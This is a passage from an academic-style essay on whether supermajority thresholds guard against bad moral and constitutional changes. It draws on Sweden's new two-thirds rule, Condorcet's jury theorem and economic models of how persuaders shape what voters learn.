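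### Sweden adds a two-thirds requirement

Sweden has decided to add a high threshold to its delay requirement. Under an amendment the Riksdag approved on November 4, a constitutional change will need the support of more than half of all members (175 of 349) in a first vote before an election, and two thirds (233) in a second vote after it. The rule takes effect on April 1, 2027. It also covers the slower way of changing the Riksdag Act, so waiting for an election will lower the requirement there only from three quarters to two thirds.

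*Sweden Locks In Democratic Safeguards* (Teige, 2026) reports a vote of 284 to 61. Party totals in *Stärkt skydd för demokratin och domstolarnas oberoende (vilande grundlagsförslag)* (Konstitutionsutskottet, 2026) show that all 61 opponents were from the Sweden Democrats, an anti-immigration party. Unlike Florida's 60 percent rule, Sweden's rule would have passed under the threshold it sets.

The Swedish government wrote in its 2025 bill that the old procedure had prevented hasty decisions and worked well. Parties had usually sought broad agreement, and parliament had passed about half of the 90 laws that created or changed parts of the constitution since 1975 without a recorded vote. But no rule required broad agreement, so a narrow majority that survived one election could rewrite central parts of the constitution to strengthen its own position. Because abstentions didn't count, it could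 do so with the votes of fewer than half of all members. The government also wanted to protect basic principles from a sudden surge of public opinion.

Ruotsi writes that the government had Hungary and Poland in mind when it ordered the review in 2020. But Hungary is weak support for a two-thirds rule, because Fidesz won two thirds of the seats in both 2010 and 2014. Sweden's new procedure would have delayed Fidesz's constitution but not stopped it. The rule should restrain Swedish parties better, since the largest party, the Social Democrats, has 99 of the 349 seats.

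The Sweden Democrats supported a two-thirds requirement for constitutional amendments in an all-party committee in 2023 but opposed it in 2025. Their motion, by Rubbestad, *med anledning av prop. 2024/25:165 Stärkt skydd för demokratin och domstolarnas oberoende*, argued that two votes with an election between them already gave strong protection, and that the new rule would let a fairly small minority block urgent changes. The party wanted two thirds only for the provisions most central to democracy, noting that Sweden's constitution also covers matters such as compensation for limits on the use of private land. The government had already rejected that approach in its bill because it considered it hard to single out some provisions as more important than others.

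Social scientists at Stockholm University opposed the change for another reason. They feared that a constitution too rigid to amend would gradually become irrelevant. Some groups thought the proposal was too weak. Civil Rights Defenders wanted to require a two-thirds majority in both votes for changes to basic rights. The government refused, partly because a third of the members of parliament could already force a referendum after the first vote.

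The Sweden Democrats also said that the rule gave the Social Democrats a veto in practice, according to Fria Tider's *SD kräver folkomröstning om grundlagsändringen*. That is an exaggeration, because blocking an amendment takes 117 members and the Social Democrats would need 18 from other parties, though the Left Party alone could supply them. Under the old rules, 117 members could only send an amendment to a referendum. The Sweden Democrats tried to use that power against the two-thirds rule, but the Riksdag voted down their request in October 2025.

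### Persuaders who can wait

Supporters of high thresholds can reply that delay stops only persuasion that wears off. In the example where 47 percent of a community would favor a norm after careful thought and a clever campaign adds five points, the norm wins both votes if the campaign can keep its 52 percent for a year. A 60 percent rule would block it. A year of paid canvassing might be too expensive for most campaigners, but AI systems can keep writing messages cheaply. How long each message's effect lasts matters less if the persuader can renew it just before the second vote, whose date everyone knows.

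The Swedish government even counted it as an advantage of its procedure that a majority could use the time before the election to build public support for its amendment. Opponents can use the same time to check the campaign's claims and tell voters which ones were false. This helps more if the campaign relied on claims people can check, such as how often sows injure each other outside crates, than if it worked by changing how people feel about pigs.

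Delay also harms people who suffer under the old norm, though a high threshold can harm them for much longer. If support stays at 56 percent, requiring a second majority vote a year later keeps a bad norm in force for that year, while a 60 percent rule keeps it in force until at least 4 percent of voters change their minds. The objection to delay is stronger when support is already high. If 65 percent of voters want to abolish capital punishment, a single vote with a 60 percent threshold ends executions at once, but a two-vote rule allows another year of them.

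A threshold that falls over time could reduce this drawback. If a norm could pass immediately with 60 percent, or after a year with a second majority, the 65 percent could abolish capital punishment immediately and a steady 56 percent could do so a year later. But the proposal whose support fell from 62 to 48 percent would also pass. Raising the first threshold to two thirds would stop that proposal, but it would also make the 65 percent wait. A legislature could instead suspend executions after the first vote and decide on abolition at the second. No prisoners would be executed during the delay, and the legislature could still keep the death penalty if support for abolition faded.

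## What the size of a majority shows about a moral claim

A 60 percent threshold guards against bad norms only if norms with 60 percent support are right more often than norms with 52 percent. Its defenders must also explain why the rule should require a percentage of the vote rather than a lead of a fixed number of votes. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, worked out what a vote count can show about the truth. His results support trusting majorities under certain conditions, but they give little support to thresholds set as percentages.

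### Condorcet's jury theorem

The theorem concerns a group choosing between two options, one of which is right. It assumes that every voter has the same chance *p*, above one half, of voting for the right option. It also assumes that votes are independent, so knowing whether one person voted correctly does not help predict whether another did. Under simple majority rule, the group is then more likely to be right than any single member, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows.

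If *p* is 0.55, one voter is right 55 percent of the time. The majority in a group of three voters is right 57 percent of the time, in a group of 101 voters 84 percent, and in a group of 1,001 voters 99.9 percent. The votes behave like tosses of a coin weighted slightly towards the truth, where the wrong side often comes up in most of a few tosses but hardly ever in most of a thousand.

The theorem works just as strongly in reverse. If *p* is 0.45, a majority of 1,001 voters is wrong 99.9 percent of the time. Condorcet wrote that a very large assembly will probably combine ignorance with prejudice, so that on many questions its members do worse than chance (quoted in List 2003, *What is special about the proportion?*).

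### Whether voters can track a moral answer

Whether a man fired a gun is a question with a correct answer, so a jury can get it right or wrong. The theorem applies to a community's vote on assisted dying only if one option is better regardless of how the vote turns out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* calls this the controversial philosophical premise of all such theorems. Some critics deny that moral and political questions have correct answers at all. If they are right, a large majority in a vote on assisted dying shows only that many people want the same thing, as it would in a vote on what color to paint the town hall. List accepts that some political decisions may be like this. For those decisions, a supermajority rule could not reduce mistakes and would need another defense, such as the protection of minorities.

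The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that the theorem requires less than these critics suppose. It can apply even if a society constructed its moral facts, provided that it did so before the vote. If the members of a medical association already agree that a patient's consent comes first, they can be right or wrong about whether a new rule on sedation respects it. This reply helps least with the most important moral changes. Someone who opposed slavery in Florida in 1838 was attacking standards that most voters shared, so she would have been wrong by definition if being right meant fitting those standards.

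For the size of a majority to be good evidence about a moral claim, voters must also be answering the same question. In Florida's 2024 abortion vote, one voter may have considered whether abortion is wrong, another whether the state should punish it, and a third whether her daughter might need one. Their combined votes are weak evidence about any of these questions.

Even if there is one question with one right answer, voters must be more likely than not to find it. Nobody has an answer key for moral questions, so people tend to judge other voters' reliability by whether those voters agree with them. A reformer who thinks that most people were wrong about slavery for centuries, and are wrong about farm animals now, may put *p* below one half on the very questions she campaigns about. The theorem then implies that she should treat a larger majority for the old norm as stronger evidence against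 it.

### A lead of 15 votes

After a vote, a community knows the count and wants to know how likely the winning side is to be right. List (2004), in *On the Significance of the Absolute Margin*, derives the answer from Condorcet's assumptions. Suppose that *h* people vote for a norm and *k* against. Each of them votes for it with probability *p* if it is right and 1 − *p* if it is wrong. By Bayes' rule, each vote in favor multiplies the odds that the norm is right by *p*/(1 − *p*), and each vote against divides them by the same number. One vote for and one against cancel out, which leaves only the lead:

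odds after the vote = odds before the vote × (*p*/(1 − *p*))^(*h* − *k*)

Condorcet's formula left out the odds, before the vote, that the norm was right, in effect assuming that they were even. With even odds and *p* at 0.55, each vote of the lead multiplies the odds by 1.22. A lead of 15 votes brings them to about 20 to one, or a probability of 95 percent. Counts of 58 to 43 and 508 to 493 both give this result, although the first majority is 57 percent and the second is less than 51 percent. A unanimous vote of 12 gives only 92 percent. If the norm had seemed just 10 percent likely to be right before the vote, a lead of 15 would raise that to 69 percent.

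The same share of the vote therefore means different things in bodies of different sizes. The table again assumes even odds and a *p* of 0.55:

| Voters | Count at 60 percent | Chance that the norm is right | Count needed for at least 95 percent confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 9–6 | 65 percent | 15–0 |
| 25 | 15–10 | 73 percent | 20–5 |
| 50 | 30–20 | 88 percent | 33–17 |
| 100 | 60–40 | 98 percent | 58–42 |
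| 1,000 | 600–400 | almost 100 percent | 508–492 |

A 60 percent rule lets a committee of 15 adopt a norm that has a one in three chance of being wrong. In a body of 1,000, the rule blocks a norm that wins 590 to 410, even though on these assumptions the norm is almost certainly right.

List concludes that a body worried about mistakes should require a fixed lead. Once the body decides how sure it must be, for instance by the *W*/(*W* + *M*) standard, it can use the formula to calculate the lead it needs. With even starting odds and *p* at 0.55, a standard of 75 percent requires a lead of six votes and a standard of 99 percent requires 23, whether the body has 100 members or 100,000. List applies the point to the United States Constitution, which requires three quarters of the states to ratify an amendment. That meant ten of the original 13 states, a lead of seven, and now means 38 of 50,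 a lead of 26. If the purpose is to avoid mistakes, having more states is no reason to require a larger lead.

The formula also shows that a 60 percent vote is very different from a 60 percent probability that the norm is right. For a body of 100, adopting norms at 60 to 40 but not at 59 to 41 is the best rule only if wrongly adopting a norm is about 37 to 55 times as bad as wrongly rejecting one. Few supporters of Florida's threshold would claim that this is true of every amendment.

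A high required share can also keep right norms from passing. If *p* is 0.55, a right norm wins close to 55 percent of the vote in a large electorate and almost never gets 60. Fey (2001), in *A Note on the Condorcet Jury Theorem with Supermajority Voting Rules*, proves a general version for symmetrical supermajority rules, allowing some voters to be better judges than others. A large enough electorate will almost certainly choose the right option if voters' average chance of being right is above the required share, and will almost certainly fail to if it is below. In a small body, an average slightly above the required share does not make the right choice nearly certain. Fey calculates that 100 voters who are each right 67.3 percent of the time will reach a correct two-thirds decision only 57.5 percent of the time.

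Fey considers a failure to decide as bad as a wrong decision, which most defenders of high thresholds would dispute. He acknowledges that a higher threshold also makes wrong decisions rarer. If a body of 100 members, each with a 55 percent chance of judging correctly (*p* = 0.55), moves from simple majority rule to a 60 percent rule, its chance of adopting a wrong norm falls from about 13 percent to 0.2 percent, while its chance of adopting a right one falls from 82 percent to 18 percent.

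Requiring a lead would also help with the main drawback of symmetrical supermajority rules, which is that they often give no verdict. Goodin and List note that if each side needs the same lead in votes, the chance of no verdict shrinks towards zero as the electorate grows. This again depends on Condorcet's assumptions about voters.

### When the share does matter

One of those assumptions is that voters are equally good at recognizing right norms and wrong ones. List shows that his conclusion fails without it. Suppose that voters accept a right norm 70 percent of the time but reject a wrong one only 60 percent of the time, perhaps because new ideas excite them. A vote for the norm then multiplies the odds that it is right by 0.7/0.4, or 1.75, while a vote against halves them, so each pair of opposing votes lowers the odds instead of canceling out. With even starting odds, a count of 58 to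 43 makes the norm 93 percent likely to be right, but a count of 508 to 493, which has the same margin, makes it almost certainly wrong because it adds 450 such pairs.

In a large electorate of this kind, the vote is evidence for the norm only if more than about 55 percent of voters support it. A threshold set as a share of the vote then makes sense, although List points out that no single share is exactly right for bodies of every size. But voters may instead be better at rejecting wrong norms than at accepting right ones. If they accept a right norm 60 percent of the time and reject a wrong one 70 percent of the time, as people with a status-quo bias might, any share above about 45 percent is evidence for the norm. Someone who defends a high threshold on these grounds therefore has to show that voters are too ready to accept new norms. If voters are too attached to old ones, the same reasoning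 supports a threshold below one half.

List also finds that the majority's share of the vote would matter alone, whatever the size of the body, only if each voter's chance of being right fell towards one half at a particular rate as the body grew. In one of his examples, voters are right about 70 percent of the time in a body of 12 and 52.5 percent in a body of 100. With even starting odds, a two-thirds majority is then 97 percent likely to be right in either body. Members of large bodies may well prepare less, since each has less influence, but List has no evidence that their reliability falls at this exact rate. If their reliability did fall this way, the jury theorem would fail, and larger bodies would become less and less likely to give a right norm two thirds of the vote.

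In a statewide election, the formula based on the lead gives absurd answers. The Florida amendment led by 1,522,379 votes. If voters were independent and each was right 50.1 percent of the time, the odds that the majority was right would be more than 10^2,600 to one. At 49.9 percent, the odds that it was wrong would be just as great. No referendum justifies that much certainty, especially when such a small change in *p* reverses the answer.

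Goodin and Estlund (2004), in *The persuasiveness of democratic majorities*, suggest using a vote's result to estimate *p*, the probability that each voter is right. In a large electorate of independent voters, the share voting correctly will be very close to *p*. A 60–40 result therefore means that voters were right either about 60 percent or about 40 percent of the time, and an observer has to decide which is more believable. A landslide can then be evidence that the majority is right. Someone who finds it 20 times as plausible that voters are 70 percent reliable as that they are 30 percent reliable can be 95 percent confident that a 70–30 majority is right. If the same person finds 50.1 percent and 49.9 percent reliability about equally plausible, they learn almost nothing from a vote that close.

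On this approach, Florida's voters were right about 57 percent of the time or about 43 percent of the time. People who support abortion rights will find the first figure more believable, and people who think abortion kills a child will favor the second. The vote cannot settle which group is correct, because each will judge the voters' reliability by its own view of abortion. A larger majority would be more persuasive only to people who had some other reason to trust the voters' moral judgment.

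### One source behind many votes

Persuasion most directly threatens the assumption that votes are independent. Suppose a country has 1,000 villages with 1,000 voters each, and every village votes as its priest advises. If the priests judge independently and each is right 55 percent of the time, the national majority is as reliable as a majority of 1,000 independent voters, and is right 99.9 percent of the time. If all million voters instead follow one broadcaster who is right 55 percent of the time, the majority is right 55 percent of the time, even though the vote is unanimous.

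Pivato (2017), in *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters*, works out how much common influence voters in a large electorate can share and still decide reliably. Krishna Ladha showed in 1992 that majorities can still become almost infallible as the electorate grows if the average correlation between voters is small enough. Pivato extends Ladha's result to many other voting rules, provided that the average covariance, a measure of how far voters' errors go together, shrinks towards zero as the population grows. This condition can hold in a society where people influence their neighbors, if the social network is not too densely connected. It can also hold after public deliberation if no individual has too much influence.

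Even a weak influence matters if it reaches every voter. If the average correlation between voters is 0.01, the share voting correctly in an electorate of a million varies as much as it would among 100 independent voters. A secret ballot does not solve this problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that people who never speak to each other can still make the same mistake if they read the same misleading report. In a large electorate, the majority is then about as reliable as the shared evidence. If one AI system drafts the messages that a million people read, its errors may affect all their votes.

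But following a leader does not always make a group less reliable. Estlund (1994) argues in *Opinion leaders, independence, and Condorcet's Jury Theorem* that the presence of opinion leaders does not by itself show whether votes are independent. Under certain conditions, voters can defer to leaders without losing their independence, and both they and the group become more competent. A community that takes advice on sow housing from many vets, each with experience of different farms, might vote better than one whose members rely on their own impressions.

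Shared error can produce very large majorities. Goodin and Estlund give the example of the 1964 Gulf of Tonkin resolution, which authorized military force in Vietnam with only two senators opposed. It is hard to believe that senators are right about such matters almost every time, or wrong almost every time, so Goodin and Estlund think the senators were relying on the same false account from President Lyndon Johnson. Any threshold short of unanimity would have let the resolution through. They also describe an electorate, 90 percent white and 10 percent black, that splits 90 to 10 on a racially charged question. Such a result may reflect the voters' race rather than the merits.

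### A campaign in a large electorate

A simple model with invented numbers shows when a 60 percent threshold can correct for persuasion. Suppose voters are right 55 percent of the time before any campaign. In a large electorate, a right norm then starts with 55 percent support and a wrong one with 45. Now suppose a campaign for change converts 20 percent of its opponents, whether or not its norm is right. The right norm gains 20 percent of 45, or nine points, and reaches 64 percent. The wrong norm gains 20 percent of 55, or 11 points, and reaches 56. A campaign to keep the default likewise converts 20 percent of those who support change.

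| Who persuades | Support for a right norm | Support for a wrong norm | Simple majority rule adopts | 60 percent rule adopts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 55 percent | 45 percent | Right norm only | Neither |
| Supporters of the norm | 64 percent | 56 percent | Both | Right norm only |
| Both sides | 53 percent | 47 percent | Right norm only | Neither |
| Defenders of the default | 44 percent | 36 percent | Neither | Neither |

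The second row is the best case for a high threshold. Only supporters of the norm campaign, so simple majority rule lets both norms through, while the 60 percent rule stops only the wrong one. If both sides campaign equally well, their efforts largely cancel out. Simple majority rule then gets the right result, and the 60 percent rule blocks a norm that the community should adopt. If only defenders of the default campaign, a threshold of 40 percent would be needed to let the right norm through and stop the wrong one.

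In this model, the threshold midway between the two norms is always 50 percent plus half the difference between the two sides' conversion rates. To set its threshold there, a community would have to know in advance which side would persuade better and by how much, and Florida's voters set theirs 18 years before the abortion campaign.

When only supporters campaign, the 60 percent threshold can still separate right norms from wrong ones, but only if all campaigns convert about the same share of opponents, and that share is between about 11 and 27 percent. Below that range neither norm reaches 60 percent, and above it both do. If campaigns differ in effectiveness, a right norm whose supporters convert 10 percent of opponents gets 59.5 percent and fails, while a wrong norm whose supporters convert 30 percent gets 61.5 percent and passes. The size of the majority then depends more on how effective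 the campaign was than on whether the norm is right. Experiments are needed to find out how many opponents a real campaign can convert.

### Voting with the threshold in mind

The discussion so far has assumed that each voter votes for the option that seems right. Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer's *Convicting the Innocent* (1998) models jurors who take the voting rule into account. According to List, a unanimity rule in this model leads to more wrongful convictions and more wrongful acquittals than several less demanding rules, including simple majority rule.

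The reason is that a juror's vote matters only when it decides the verdict. Suppose that a jury of 11 must be unanimous to convict, that each juror's private impression of the case is right 60 percent of the time, and that guilt and innocence seem equally likely beforehand. A juror whose impression is that the defendant is innocent can change the verdict only if the other ten all vote to convict. If they are voting on their own impressions, then ten impressions point to guilt and only hers points to innocence. By the margin formula, the defendant is then 97 percent likely to be guilty, so she should vote to convict despite her doubts.

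The other jurors can reason in the same way, which makes their votes to convict less informative. If the jurors consider convicting an innocent defendant and acquitting a guilty one equally bad, then in the model's equilibrium a juror whose own impression is that the defendant is innocent votes to convict about 82 percent of the time. The jury then convicts 28 percent of innocent defendants and acquits 57 percent of guilty ones. Under simple majority rule, with each juror voting on their own impression, it would make each mistake about 25 percent of the time. A church council that required unanimity to adopt a new norm could likewise adopt wrong norms more often than one that decided by majority.

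Serena Guarnaschelli, Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey tested the theory in *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000), using groups of three or six people who each received private information. Under unanimity, many participants voted for the equivalent of conviction when their own information pointed to innocence, roughly as the theory predicts. But the groups made fewer wrongful convictions under unanimity than under majority rule, which contradicts the theory's most striking claim. People therefore seem to reason as the theory describes, at least in a laboratory, but it is less certain that this harms group decisions.

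The same reasoning applies to a 60 percent rule. In a body of 100, one member's vote is decisive only if the other 99 split 59 to 40. If *p* is 0.55 and the others vote on their own judgment, a member with doubts about the norm should conclude that, given such a split, the norm is 97 percent likely to be right, and should vote for it. If many members think this way, the norm passes more easily than one would expect from the threshold. This need not lead to bad decisions. Pivato cites a proof by Andrew McLennan that when all voters want the group to find the right answer, no voter gains by departing from the way of voting that gives the group the best chance of finding it.

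Members of a jury or an ethics committee may share that aim. But in a dispute over abortion, many voters would not take 59 opposing votes as a reason to change their own, because they think those 59 people are mistaken about what is right. They will vote against the norm whether or not their votes are decisive, and the threshold will give those votes their full extra weight.

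## Whether a higher threshold forces persuaders to offer better arguments

Campaign organizers know in advance how many votes they need. If a narrow majority is no longer enough, they may have to commission better research or make a more honest case, so a higher threshold could improve what voters hear. Economists have examined this idea with models in which a persuader never lies but chooses what voters will find out. Under certain conditions, the models suggest that a higher threshold leads persuaders who want change to give voters better information. They suggest the opposite effect on persuaders who defend the default.

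### Three farmers and one test

In *Persuading Voters*, Alonso and Câmara (2016) study a group that must choose between a proposal and the default. How good the proposal would be for each voter depends on a fact that nobody yet knows. A persuader who wants the proposal to pass designs a test of that fact, and everyone sees the design and the result. The voters update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, and each supports whichever option now looks better for them. The proposal passes if at least *k* of the *n* voters support it.

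Their smallest example has three voters and three equally likely possibilities. It could describe three farmers voting on a welfare code that will allow only one housing system for sows. Each farmer uses a different system, and nobody knows which one meets the code. If the code passes, the farmer whose system qualifies would gain 1.1 from new customers, and the other two would each lose 1 from rebuilding. Before any test, each farmer expects to lose 0.3 from the code ((1.1 − 1 − 1)/3 = −0.3), so all three would vote against it. A test that identified the qualifying system would not help the persuader either, since the two losers would vote the code down.

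The persuader can instead commission a test that identifies one system that does not qualify. Suppose it rules out the third farmer's system. The other two farmers now each have an even chance of winning, so the code is worth (1.1 − 1)/2, or 0.05, to each of them, and they vote for it. If the test rules out another system, a different pair of farmers forms the majority. Two systems always fail, so the test can always identify one, and the code always passes under simple majority rule. Before the test, each farmer therefore expects to lose 0.3, the same as if the code were adopted without a test.

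Every result of this test is true, and all three farmers hear it. The persuader wins because each result leads a different pair of farmers to expect a gain, and two votes are enough. She could never win under a unanimity rule, because the farmers' gains and losses add up to −0.9 whichever system qualifies. Whatever the evidence, at least one farmer expects to lose and votes no.

### How a higher threshold can improve the evidence

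Unanimity protects the farmers by blocking the code, and the evidence gets no better. A higher threshold can also lead the persuader to run a more revealing test. Alonso and Câmara, in *On-Line Appendix*, a supplement to their paper, give payoffs for three voters that can illustrate this. Suppose the three members of an ethics committee vote on whether to permit assisted dying, and the value of the change to each member depends on how well the safeguards against abuse work:

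| Safeguards | Chance | Member A | Member B | Member C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work well | 20 percent | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Work poorly | 10 percent | −0.5 | −1.5 | −0.8 |
| Fail | 70 percent | −6 | −2 | −3 |

All three want the change only if the safeguards work well, and they rank the possibilities in the same order. But A mainly fears outright failure, while B minds poor safeguards almost as much as outright failure.

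Under simple majority rule, the persuader's best study has three possible findings. The first rules out failure and leaves a 44 percent chance that the safeguards work well, which satisfies A but not B. The second rules out poor safeguards and leaves a 75 percent chance that they work well, which satisfies B but not A. Either finding leaves C undecided, and undecided voters in the model side with the persuader. The third finding is that the safeguards fail, and the committee then rejects the change. However, when the safeguards fail, the study still produces the second finding 5.7 percent of the time, and B and C then approve the change.

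Under unanimity, a favorable finding has to satisfy A and B at once. The persuader must then design a study that gives false reassurance less often, in 3.6 percent of the cases in which the safeguards fail. The payoffs give these results, with each member's average gain or loss measured against keeping the old norm:

| Rule | Change passes | Safeguards work well, if it passes | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
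| Two of three votes | 34 percent | 59 percent | −0.09 | −0.03 | 0 |
| All three votes | 32.5 percent | 62 percent | 0 | 0 | +0.045 |
| Any rule, if members know the truth | 20 percent | 100 percent | +0.2 | +0.2 | +0.2 |

Unanimity improves the evidence slightly and leaves nobody worse off. But even when every member has a veto, the change passes far more often than it would if members knew the truth, and they get little of the benefit that full knowledge would bring.

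### When voters should want a higher threshold

Alonso and Câmara prove that when a proposal needs *k* votes, and *k* is less than the full number of voters, at most *k* − 1 voters can gain from the persuader's evidence, compared with voting on what they already believed. If *k* voters gained, the persuader could make the evidence less informative, win more often and still keep their votes. In a body of 101 under simple majority rule, at most 50 members can gain, so the evidence never makes a majority better off. They also prove that nobody can be worse off under unanimity, because anyone who expected to lose would veto the proposal.

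Intermediate thresholds, such as 60 percent, require stronger assumptions. A majority of voters does at least as well under any supermajority rule as under simple majority rule if the number of voters is odd, they would reject the proposal under simple majority rule without further evidence, and they all rank the possible facts in the same order, from best news about the proposal to worst. If the voters would also all agree on the decision once they knew the truth, as the committee members would, raising the threshold never leaves any voter worse off, up to and including unanimity.

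The assumption about ranking matters. In another of Alonso and Câmara's examples, five voters all want the proposal in one state of the world and reject it in the other two, but they disagree about which of those two is worse. Three of the five are strictly better off when the proposal needs three votes than when it needs four.

In moral disputes, the same fact often makes a proposal more attractive to some voters and less attractive to others. Evidence that a ban on abortion would greatly reduce the number of abortions makes the ban more attractive to people who think abortion kills a child and less attractive to people who think women are entitled to one. The result for intermediate thresholds does not cover such a vote, but it fits disputes in which everyone hopes for the same facts, as when a community would permit assisted dying if it could be sure that nobody would be pressured into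 it.

### Larger electorates

A persuader who faces millions of voters can't know what each of them wants. *The comparative statics of persuasion* (Curello and Sinander, 2024) models this by giving each voter a private standard for how good the proposal must be to win their vote. The persuader knows only how these standards are distributed. If the distribution has a single peak and suitably thin tails (technically, a strictly log-concave density), she reveals more when the number of votes needed rises, or when the electorate shrinks and the number of votes needed stays the same. She reveals more in the sense that anyone deciding alone, and caring only about the proposal's expected value, would prefer the evidence she provides under the higher threshold.

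The following example illustrates this with a formula for very large electorates from *Public Persuasion in Elections* (Sun, Schram and Sloof, 2022). Suppose that a norm's quality is equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1, and that the minimum quality voters require is spread evenly from 0 to 1, so the median voter wants the norm only if its quality is above 0.5. If the quality is above some cut-off, a persuader who always wants the norm to pass will reveal only that it is above the cut-off.

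Under simple majority rule, the persuader can set the cut-off at 0. Voters who hear that the quality is above 0 expect it to be 0.5 on average, which is just enough to win half of them. Under a 60 percent rule, she must also win voters who require an expected quality of 0.6, so she has to raise the cut-off to 0.2. At 75 percent she has to raise it to 0.5, and the norm then passes exactly when the median voter would want it if fully informed. This is the best case for a high threshold in any of these models, because the threshold corrects for a lone persuader's slanting of the evidence towards change. At 90 percent the cut-off is 0.8, and the community rejects some norms that most of its members would want.

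### Persuaders who defend the default

In all these examples the persuader wants change. Alonso and Câmara note in their supplement that one can analyze a persuader who prefers the default by swapping the two options. Their threshold theorems concern a persuader who wants change, so what follows is an inference from them.

If a new norm needs *k* of *n* votes to pass, defenders of the old norm need only *n* − *k* + 1 to block it. In a body of 101 with a 60 percent rule, supporters need 61 votes and defenders need 41. By the same reasoning as before, at most 40 members can gain from the defenders' evidence, so at least 61 do not. Under simple majority rule, each side needs 51 votes, and up to 50 members can gain from either side's evidence. A higher threshold therefore protects more voters from harm from supporters' evidence but exposes more of them to harm from defenders' evidence.

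The effect is most extreme in the committee example. Suppose the payoffs in the first table now describe keeping an old norm instead of adopting a new one, so that all three members start out in favor of change. Under simple majority rule, the defender needs two votes and blocks the change 34 percent of the time. If change requires unanimity, the defender needs only one vote and blocks it 37.5 percent of the time, the figure Alonso and Câmara calculate for a persuader who needs a single vote. The average losses under unanimity are 0.3 for A, 0.1 for B and 0.105 for C, compared with 0.09, 0.03 and 0 under simple majority rule.

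The large-electorate example can be reversed in the same way. Suppose voters' bars are spread evenly from −1 to 0, so the median voter wants the norm whenever its quality is above −0.5, and the norm would pass if nobody campaigned. When the quality is below some cut-off, a defender tells voters only that it is below the cut-off. Under simple majority rule, the cut-off can be as high as 0, because voters who hear that the quality is below 0 expect it to be −0.5, and half of them turn against the norm. Under a 60 percent rule, the defender has to turn only 40 percent of voters, so the cut-off can be as high as 0.2.

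| Threshold | Supporter persuades: norm passes against the median voter's informed wishes | Defender persuades: norm fails against the median voter's informed wishes |
|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 25 percent of the time | 25 percent of the time |
| 60 percent | 15 percent | 35 percent |
| 75 percent | never | 50 percent |

With these numbers, each rise in the threshold prevents as many mistakes of one kind as it adds of the other. If a lone persuader were equally likely to be on either side, moving from a simple majority to 75 percent would not change the total number of mistakes. Different distributions would change the balance, but Sun and colleagues find the same opposing effects more generally. As the required share rises, the deciding voter becomes harder to persuade to accept a reform and easier to persuade to keep the status quo. Defenders of high thresholds therefore need evidence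 that the persuaders they worry about mostly want change.

### What a moral argument has in common with a test

These models describe a persuader who runs a test, and much moral persuasion looks quite different.

In the models, voters understand how the persuader selected the evidence. The three farmers, for example, know that the test will always rule out somebody's system, and they allow for that. Voters who did not would be much easier to persuade. Gradwohl, Heller and Hillman (2022) point out in *Social Media and Democracy* that a persuader who always sends the message that her side is right achieves nothing if voters know she always sends it. If they don't know, the message may work just as well when she needs 60 percent of the vote as when she needs 51. The higher threshold would then give her a reason to repeat the message to more people, but no reason to make it more informative.

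The persuader also has to publish the result of her test even if it goes against her, but a campaign can withhold arguments that fail. It can have an AI system draft a hundred arguments for a norm, try them on focus groups and publish only the one that moves the most people. A higher threshold gives the campaign a stronger reason to search for a more persuasive argument, which may not be a sounder one. Voters could discount the argument they heard if they knew about the ninety-nine discarded drafts, but they will rarely know about them.

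The persuader in these models also needs a fact to test, because persuasion changes only what voters believe, not what they care about. A study can help answer whether sows injure each other more outside crates, or whether doctors follow the safeguards for assisted dying, but not whether a sow's suffering matters as much as a farmer's income. A campaigner who persuaded the three farmers to care more about their animals would change the payoffs, and the theorems don't cover how a threshold would affect such a campaign. One could treat the rightness of a norm as the unknown fact, and arguments as evidence about it, only if voters agreed on how likely each argument would be to turn up if the norm were wrong, which is usually part of what they disagree about.

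Where the dispute does depend on facts, a community could ask for better evidence directly. Alonso and Câmara note that voters who share the same ranking, and would agree once they knew the truth, could do better than under unanimity if they promised to reject any proposal without a fully informative test and to decide by simple majority once they had one. A threshold is easier to enforce, because a majority would want to break this promise whenever the evidence was good but imperfect, and a court would struggle to judge whether a test had been informative enough. A legislature could still require an independent review before any vote on sow housing. Even an imperfect review could limit what a persuader could hide, and it would not give 41 percent of the voters a veto.

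### Messages that only one voter sees

Everyone in these models hears the same evidence, but a campaign that writes to voters individually can send different messages even to those who want the same thing.

Gradwohl and colleagues study a social media platform that wants voters to choose option A, whether or not it is better for them. In their example, each voter has private information that is right 55 percent of the time. If A is better, the platform tells everyone so. If B is better, it tells 30 percent of voters the truth and tells the rest that A is better. Voters know this rule, but a voter whose private information favors B should still think A is 54 percent likely to be better after hearing that it is. She votes for A, as does everyone else who gets that message. So when B is better, A wins about 70 percent of the vote, enough to clear a 60 percent or two-thirds threshold.

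Once voters' own information is right more than about 71 percent of the time, the platform cannot use messages of this kind to give the wrong option a majority. To see why, suppose that the platform's messages are about as reliable as what voters already know, but wrongly favor B slightly more often than they wrongly favor A. Voters therefore give a message for A slightly more weight than their own information, and a message for B slightly less. A voter then opposes A only if her own information and the message both favor B. If each is right about 70 percent of the time, both favor B for only 49 percent of voters when B is better, so A narrowly wins. Gradwohl and colleagues find that with voters this well informed, only messages that tilt against the platform's own side can work.

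By the same calculation, if A is a new norm that needs 60 percent of the vote, the platform has to keep opposition to 40 percent, and it fails once voters are right more than about 63 percent of the time. If A is the default, the platform needs only 40 percent of the vote and can succeed until voters are right about 77 percent of the time. A 60 percent rule therefore makes it harder to manipulate voters into adopting a new norm, but easier to manipulate them into keeping the existing one.

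Voters in that model choose whichever option looks better to them. *Persuasion and Information Aggregation in Elections* (Heese and Lauermann, 2019) instead assumes that voters vote as if their own vote will decide the result. Each voter again has some information of her own. With no persuader, a large electorate almost certainly makes the choice it would make if everyone knew the truth. Neither extra public evidence nor private messages with independent errors can change this. But if the persuader coordinates the private messages, there is an equilibrium in which almost any large electorate does what the persuader wants, even if that is the opposite of what it would choose with full information.

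The persuader nearly always sends every voter the truth. On rare occasions she sends a few voters a false message and the rest an empty one. A vote matters only when the result is close, which in this equilibrium is most likely on those rare occasions. A voter who receives a non-empty message therefore concludes that, if her vote matters, the message is false, and she votes against it. Because every voter has nearly always received the truth, the majority usually votes against it.

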